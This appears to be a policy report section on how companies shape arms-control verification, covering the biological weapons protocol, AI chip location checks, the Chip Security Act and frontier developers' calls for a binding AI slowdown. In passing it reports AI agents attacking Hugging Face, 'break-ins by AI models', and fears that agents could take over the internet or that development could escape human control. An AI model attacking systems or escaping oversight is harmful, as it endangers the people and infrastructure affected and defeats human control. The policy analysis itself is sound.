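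### Drug companies and the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995, its members began negotiating an additional agreement, called a protocol, to create one. The draft combined yearly declarations, visits to declared facilities, and investigations of suspected violations.

The American drug industry's association, PhRMA, accepted declarations and, with managed access, investigations of suspected violations. It opposed other visits, arguing that the risk to companies' secrets and reputations outweighed the visits' value. In the late 1990s, industry presidents wrote to the national security adviser and the commerce secretary to oppose even "clarification visits", as Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld. The same association had supported the chemical treaty, so its members did not object to international inspection in principle.

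On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol. *The Power of Prevention* (2001) notes that the United States was the only country to reject it. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* describes how the talks then broke down.

Mahley gave two main reasons: the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance", and it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The second included the drug industry's main complaint. But he said it was incorrect to attribute the decision to pharmaceutical lobbying, according to USINFO (2001), a US government information service. An official would probably say that whether or not it was true, so his denial is weak evidence.

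His doubts about verification had a sounder basis. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the BWC* explains that a country could grow a biological agent in a 50-litre vessel over a few weeks, without keeping a long-term stockpile. Drug companies also grow large quantities of dangerous microbes to make vaccines, so finding them in a plant is weak evidence of a weapons programme.

The industry may still have contributed to these doubts, because its demand for managed access weakened the proposed inspections. Suppose Washington would have signed only if inspections caught at least half of all violators. If full access would have caught 60% and managed access 40%, the industry's demand led Washington to reject the protocol. If full access would have caught only 30%, Washington would have refused anyway. The small scale of biological production makes the second case more likely.

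The Bush administration also seems to have disliked arms treaties in general. Shortly before the decision, the Arms Control Association, which wanted the protocol, wrote that the administration had a "demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties". Drug companies probably helped to weaken the draft and left it with fewer defenders in Washington, but there is little sign that they decided its fate.

| Condition | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
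|---|---|---|
| Early trials | Seven trial inspections with the industry's help | A badly handled visit to a Pfizer plant in 1994 |
| What a visitor could learn | Mainly which chemicals a plant holds, and how much | Microbe strains and production methods, which may be the company's main secret |
| Hiding a violation | Harder, because weapons need large quantities | Easier, because small equipment is enough |
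| Cost to companies of staying outside | Lost export sales | No comparable loss of trade |
| The US government | Presidents of both parties supported it | A new administration rejected it |

Companies and governments can change the first condition. In 2004, three years after the talks ended, CSIS published plans for trial inspections at biological plants and cited the chemical industry as the model. More than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers had drawn up the plans.

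### Checking where AI chips are

An American bill against smuggling is the nearest thing to an inspection system for AI chips. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to report possible diversions and the Commerce Department to study further methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece. The bill would enforce American export controls, but the same checks could help verify an international limit on where chips may go.

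One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. A signal in a cable travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without copying the key or moving it to another device. Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a Georgetown University research centre cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not which building it is in.

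When the bill appeared, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling the company's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But by his Senate hearing in December 2026, he accepted that it was happening, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

In between, Nvidia built its own location software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The software measures how long a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Nvidia first offered it as an optional update. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States,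 but gave no start date.

The American chip industry's association wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the staff never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account should be treated with some caution, but Nvidia's later announcement makes it easier to believe.

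### Remote shut-off and Chinese suspicion

Nvidia opposes chip features that the chip's owner can't control. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in way to disable chips remotely or access them secretly would be "a gift to hackers". It cites the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from 1993 that was designed to let the government read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia accepts optional software that users control.

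Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that Nvidia is attacking something the bill doesn't contain. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the bill doesn't require features "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The clause answers the complaint about shut-off, but not every security concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks might also be unreliable and fail to work at scale.

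Nvidia's objection to remote shut-off matters more for a treaty than for this bill. Without that feature, chips could help reveal a violation, but governments would have to stop it by other means. A government could order Nvidia to build the feature anyway, though it would then have to persuade foreign buyers that only the agreed authority could use it.

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden access, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied it. A location check that reports to an American company's servers is unlikely to reassure Beijing, even if it reveals only distance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is open source. Chinese experts can therefore read its code, but they can't inspect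 the chips' circuits as easily.

A treaty between the two countries would also have to cover Huawei's chips, and Nvidia has no influence over how those work. Nvidia's own older chips are a difficulty too. The Standard says the location feature was to come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features than the generation that includes the H200.

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026, but Congress had not yet passed it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version, and the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's defence bill would probably include it. Faisal writes that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach it to the final package, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. These two requirements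 could differ greatly. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, company statements and location signals as ways to comply with the bill as drafted, and a company's statement about its own chips is much weaker evidence than a signal from them.

Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and prevent them from connecting without one. Such a rule would be much closer to the remote control that Nvidia rejects.

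### Which of the earlier cases AI resembles

Counting and locating chips looks more like chemical inspection. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, and a chip's location reveals little about what its owner is doing. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, which gives the company some practical experience. But Nvidia designed the system for its own customers, so this is not yet a trial inspection in the chemical industry's sense. A treaty would need a test in which a chip owner tries to deceive the system.

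Inspecting a training run resembles inspecting a drug plant. The same chips can serve lawful or forbidden purposes, just as a vessel can grow microbes for a vaccine or a weapon. An inspector with access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, could carry the product away on a storage device. Developers therefore have more reason to resist this kind of inspection than a count of their chips.

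The trade penalty could work for AI too, though not everywhere. Martin quotes a sales executive at an American firm that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia. The executive calls new US export rules "another hurdle" but would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval for chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that Nvidia was making its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status there. Buyers who depend on American chips have much to lose by refusing checks. The United States designs its own chips and China increasingly makes its own, so the penalty would put less pressure on the two countries whose participation matters most.

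### What companies have said they would accept

Many companies have agreed in general terms to outside checks. The promises below come from documents they published or signed. The last column lists what those documents leave open.

| Check | Published or signed position | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Six companies promised to hire auditors in the September 2026 accord; signatories of the EU's code accept outside evaluators for their most capable models, with exceptions | Whether they would accept an auditor chosen by a foreign government |
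| Reports of large training runs | Microsoft proposed advance notice in 2023 | Whether other governments could see the reports |
| Customer checks | Microsoft proposed in 2023 that cloud providers should know who their customers are; Nvidia supports a law on remote access to chips | Whether providers would give customers' names to an international body |
| Inspectors on site | Anthropic has said it would accept resident outside evaluators; OpenAI's leaders proposed in 2023 an international authority able to inspect advanced systems | Who could enter a data centre, and what they could copy |

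Nvidia's support for customer checks followed new Commerce Department rules in November 2026. The rules are meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. They require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Nvidia said it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis. Its position is public, but a company gives up less by supporting existing rules than by asking for new ones.

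Nvidia also says that it visits customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there. Nvidia is the inspector on these visits, and its customers bear most of the inconvenience, so the visits provide little evidence about whether Nvidia would let foreign officials examine its chip designs. Inspectors might need to examine those designs before they could trust the data a chip reports about itself.

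OpenAI has its own reason to want more trustworthy chips. In May 2024 it called for AI processors that could prove cryptographically that they were genuine and unaltered, so that developers could protect their models from theft. The same feature could help an inspector trust what a chip reported, but OpenAI's support for it doesn't mean the company would accept inspection by that method.

Developers would probably accept a count of chips or a test of a finished model more readily than a search of their training code. This is an inference from what the companies sell and from the two arms-control cases. A company might decide differently once it saw a draft agreement that really protected its secrets.

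A developer that welcomed inspectors might still be unable to let them into the data centers it uses. If it rents its computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, the data centers' owner would also have to agree. With only the developer's consent, negotiators could promise access to a model but not to the machines that trained it.

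## Companies that ask for binding international limits

Most companies that lobbied over the Council of Europe's treaty, the EU's code and chip exports wanted fewer obligations or more sales. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers instead asked first for international standards and then for a slowdown that would also bind their own companies. If companies can widen the range of agreements a government will accept, these calls should be among the clearest examples.

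### From a US-led coalition to an arms-control treaty

At the G7 lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis addressed the leaders, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also attended. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the three wanted a coalition, led by the United States, to set rules and standards for AI. Amodei wanted to exclude China and suggested that members cooperate on access to frontier models, on trade in chips and components, and on the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Altman asked for "an international forum" that would set testing standards and assess models impartially. The lunch was private, so these accounts rest on unnamed sources and an OpenAI briefing.

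The proposed coalition would not have limited anyone's AI development, but it would have served Anthropic's commercial interests. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the June export order had just cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models. A coalition that settled who could use such models would have made another such order less likely.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to escape human control, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The signatories wanted a way to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition, Semafor reported.

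On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI models had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

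1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

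The treaty idea belongs to the third step. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) lists a treaty to slow recursive self-improvement among Anthropic's suggestions for coordination with China. The treaty would be modelled on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. The first SALT agreement on offensive weapons, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. It did not limit warheads, so both sides fitted more to each missile.

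A count of chips doesn't show what the chips are doing. If an AI treaty limited only what inspectors could count, developers would put more effort into whatever inspectors couldn't count. The American ratification record is not encouraging either, since the Senate never voted on the second SALT treaty, signed in 1979.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. That gave the idea support from three rival developers, though agreeing that AI should slow down commits a company to much less than agreeing on a limit. A few days later, Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the rest of the industry had said little of substance about Amodei's plan.

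### Fourteen days, or sixty to ninety

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) gave figures for Anthropic's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines an American law that would include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that this is longer than Anthropic's own voluntary wait of 14 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

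Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Anthropic's wait would then delay that level by 84 days, and the proposed legal wait would delay it by 360 to 540. These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. In his first essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so only the legal wait comes close to his target.

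Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected to the July petition on the grounds that Anthropic could simply wait 90 days now: "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The usual answer is that the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These invented numbers show what one company gains in each case, counting both profit and safety.

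| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6 | 1 |
| Company keeps racing | 8 | 3 |

If its rival slows down, a company gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down too. If its rival races, it gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race they get 3 each, instead of the 6 each they would get if both slowed down. A company in this position can sincerely want a binding rule and still refuse to slow down alone.

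The argument explains why a company won't give up its place in the race, but Anthropic's 14-day wait shows that a company can accept some delay on its own. People outside Anthropic can't easily tell how much longer it could have waited.

### The companies that disagree

Meta is the most direct opponent. Axios reports that on the day of the petition, Mark Zuckerberg argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Meta rejects government review before release and warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Meta would instead give officials partly trained models and technical staff to help with them. The government would see models earlier than under most rival plans but couldn't delay their release.

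Meta's warning about a month's delay is a stronger argument against Amodei's speed limit than against testing before release. If an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and holds each finished model for a month while its researchers keep working, its public models will stay five months ahead, because the delays don't add up from one model to the next. If the wait also slows research, as the speed limit is meant to do, the lead can keep shrinking.

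Developers of open models publish the weights and can't then withdraw them or monitor their use, so they could never comply with a treaty that required them to shut down a dangerous model. In July Amodei called for mandatory testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on another model's answers), which he said helped China to build strong open models. He didn't ask for a ban on open models, but Google still joined a statement supporting them that month.

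Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that open development was the safer way to build it. He may well believe this, but Nvidia would also sell fewer chips if its customers trained fewer models. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, published a reply called *Who gets to define the rules for AI*. Pielemeier and colleagues cite it as pushback from a competitor. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had been at the lunch in Évian.

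The table compares the five developers that Pielemeier and colleagues studied, with the June proposals added in the last column.

| Developer | Stopping or delaying a model | Outside testing | Other countries, including China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, assigned at random | A US-led coalition without China (June); a possible SALT-like treaty with China |
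| OpenAI | No stated position on whether the government could halt a release | Independent audits, with a federal centre as the main testing body | An international forum for testing standards (June) |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | A US-led coalition without China (June) |
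| Microsoft (2023 plan) | Licences for advanced models and for the data centres that train them | Part of the licence | None listed |
| Meta | Rejects review before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

In July, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that "everyone at the frontier of AI" agreed on third-party testing (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Meta's policy statement doesn't support his claim, although Zuckerberg later signed the White House accord, which includes outside auditors. Companies disagree even more about who may stop a release. Only Anthropic and Microsoft, whose plan is three years old, would clearly let a public body do it.

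### The charge of shutting out rivals

Critics of these proposals often say that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. If mandatory testing costs $20 million a year whatever a company's size, it takes 0.1% of the income of a developer that earns $20 billion and 20% of the income of one that earns $100 million. The larger company can absorb the cost, and it benefits if the smaller one is driven out of the market. The Next Web says this accusation follows every safety letter from a large developer, but calls it "not a proven motive".

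Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

One reply to the charge that AI companies seek regulation to crush start-ups is that a law can exempt small companies. California's 2025 safety law, which Anthropic endorsed before it passed, reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a company trying to crush start-ups would not choose that design.

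Another reply came in 2025 from Dean Ball, an analyst who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House. He claimed that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind. His claim fits the lobbying over the EU's AI Act, where the large developers mostly asked for lighter obligations. Few of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about companies using regulation against competitors. There are a few exceptions to Ball's claim. In 2021 Zuckerberg suggested that online platforms should keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for finding unlawful content, which Facebook already had. In 2023 Altman told the Senate that an agency should license the most capable models.

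Neither reply deals with rivals just behind the leader. A revenue threshold protects start-ups but not xAI or Meta, and a limit on the pace of AI development might keep those companies in second or third place. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". He probably meant to reassure American readers, but a follower would dislike an arrangement that preserves the leader's advantage.

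The same objection arises between countries. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States would have to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual agreement. American developers may find a treaty attractive partly because it would preserve their lead, but this also makes China less likely to accept it.

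### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

A treaty can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. The usual example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer. DuPont was the largest producer of these chemicals, called CFCs, and made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had resisted new limits for years, and around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes.

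In September 1986 an American industry group that included DuPont endorsed international limits on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont itself also supported worldwide limits. The American government had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most European countries had not, and by 1986 it was under legal pressure to regulate CFCs further. If new limits were coming anyway, American producers were better off with European producers facing them too. In Putnam's terms, the threat of regulation at home had raised American producers' cost of no agreement.

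DuPont also stood to gain from selling substitutes for CFCs. These cost more than CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. A worldwide limit would create a market for them, and DuPont, as a large chemical company with a head start in research, could expect a good share of it. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that this prospect drove DuPont's strategy. European officials suspected this during the negotiations.

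DuPont made the treaty easier to ratify, but the American government wanted stricter limits than the company did. In late 1986, American negotiators were already asking for an eventual near-complete phase-out of CFCs, well beyond what industry had endorsed. The treaty required a cut of half. On 4 March 1988, DuPont told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. The Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to 0 ten days later. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs only on 24 March, after a scientific panel had reported further damage to the ozone layer.

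| | CFCs in the 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the leading company would sell under the limit | Patented substitutes at a higher price | Mostly the same models, for longer |
| Share of the company's income at stake | About 2% for DuPont | Most of it for Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Threat of regulation at home | Strong | State laws, but no federal law |
| Can governments check compliance? | Yes, from production and trade figures | Partly, by counting chips |
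| The US government's position | Wanted deeper cuts than industry | Opposes global regulation |

A slowdown could still help developers' profits, because they would spend less on training and earn money from each model for longer. That benefit shrinks if they have already promised to pay for computing power, as Anthropic has. The larger difference (last row) is that DuPont's support mattered because it removed an obstacle for a government that already wanted a treaty.

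### Public calls and private drafts

The bills a company asks Congress to pass are a better guide to its position than its essays, because a bill has to specify who may do what. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

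The leaked bill was also weaker than Anthropic's own published framework, which would let an agency block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Under the bill, the government would have had to show a court that the risk was imminent, which would be hard to prove about a model that nobody had used yet. Evaluators would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

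Anthropic may have written the draft to win the Republican votes it needed, since a stricter bill would have no effect if it failed to pass. The draft is also consistent with Anthropic wanting looser rules than its essays suggested. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei argued in his second essay that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage and agrees with it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The public criticism may have changed the company's position, although Anthropic had also opposed an attempt to block state laws in 2025.

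Amodei's second essay is mostly about American law. On China, it keeps to the earlier plan of seeking coordination on safety while maintaining export controls. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Anthropic is therefore asking for an agreement with China while supporting a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would limit what Washington could offer in return. But the controls may also slow China enough to make a deal more attractive to Beijing.

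OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous", two years after he proposed licences. In 2026 he supported slowing down, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among the main donors to a super PAC network that fought state AI rules. In August, Axios described Altman as trying to take both sides of the argument.

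### The antitrust suit

American law can treat an agreement among competitors to hold back their products as a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

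The allegation looks hard to prove from public statements alone. Several executives can favour the same policy without agreeing on anything, and the companies kept releasing models. American courts have held since 1961 that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that restricts competition. They still may not privately agree to do what the law would require.

This rule gives developers a reason to ask for binding limits other than hurting rivals, because slowing down together is safer when a law requires it. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

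The government decides whether to grant an antitrust waiver and whether to prosecute. Leicht and Singer mention the argument that the president could use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating. The second of Amodei's steps involves no foreign government, but it still needs some cooperation from a White House that doesn't want it.

### Why Washington's position did not change

On 1 September 2026, before a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Altman and Huang attended the meeting, and Musk joined by video (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety and public trust. The next day, the ministers agreed on a statement and a set of "Carolina Principles", which call for investment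 in research, commercialisation and the adoption of trusted technology (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

The American position was the same eleven weeks later. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Between the two meetings, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slowing down.

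The two governments did agree in September on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. But a government can reach an understanding with one other country and still reject global rules, and this one so far seems to have little content. It is also hard to attribute to the companies, because the summer's break-ins by AI models gave both governments a reason to act and the executives a reason to speak.

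The most obvious explanation for the lack of movement is that Trump didn't want an agreement. His administration had long argued that international rules would hold the United States back against China, and Leicht and Singer wrote in September that he had shown no interest in pacing. Putnam's framework usually deals with leaders who want a deal but can't get it approved at home. Here the companies were offering to help with approval, but Trump didn't want a deal. Officials admitted privately in July that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios, but they responded with improvised domestic controls.

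The industry was also divided, and the dissenters had good access to the president. Unlike the split in Putnam's example, this one didn't help negotiators, because Meta and Nvidia were not proposing a rival treaty. A president who preferred no agreement could point to Zuckerberg and Huang as proof that serious companies agreed with him.

Even a more willing government would have had little to sign. Leicht and Singer note that the companies had not agreed on whether to define a slowdown by a model's abilities, its computing power or the way a developer divides its resources, and that the science of checking compliance was at an early stage. The requests had also changed between June, when Amodei wanted a coalition that excluded China, and September, when he wanted to coordinate with China. The two approaches can be combined, with allies agreeing first, but American diplomats would have to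 do different things for each.

China's foreign ministry gave Washington no encouragement at first, dismissing the September calls as "fearmongering". Singer suspects that the dismissal reflected the rivalry between the two countries, and that China's position could change if its developers began to see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Xi's appeal for cooperation in Shenzhen was friendlier, but he risked little by making it because Washington had already refused global rules.

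The next test is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the United States, as host, has pared back the agenda. One of the three remaining themes is innovation through technology, including "super intelligence", so the leaders could discuss the companies' requests there.
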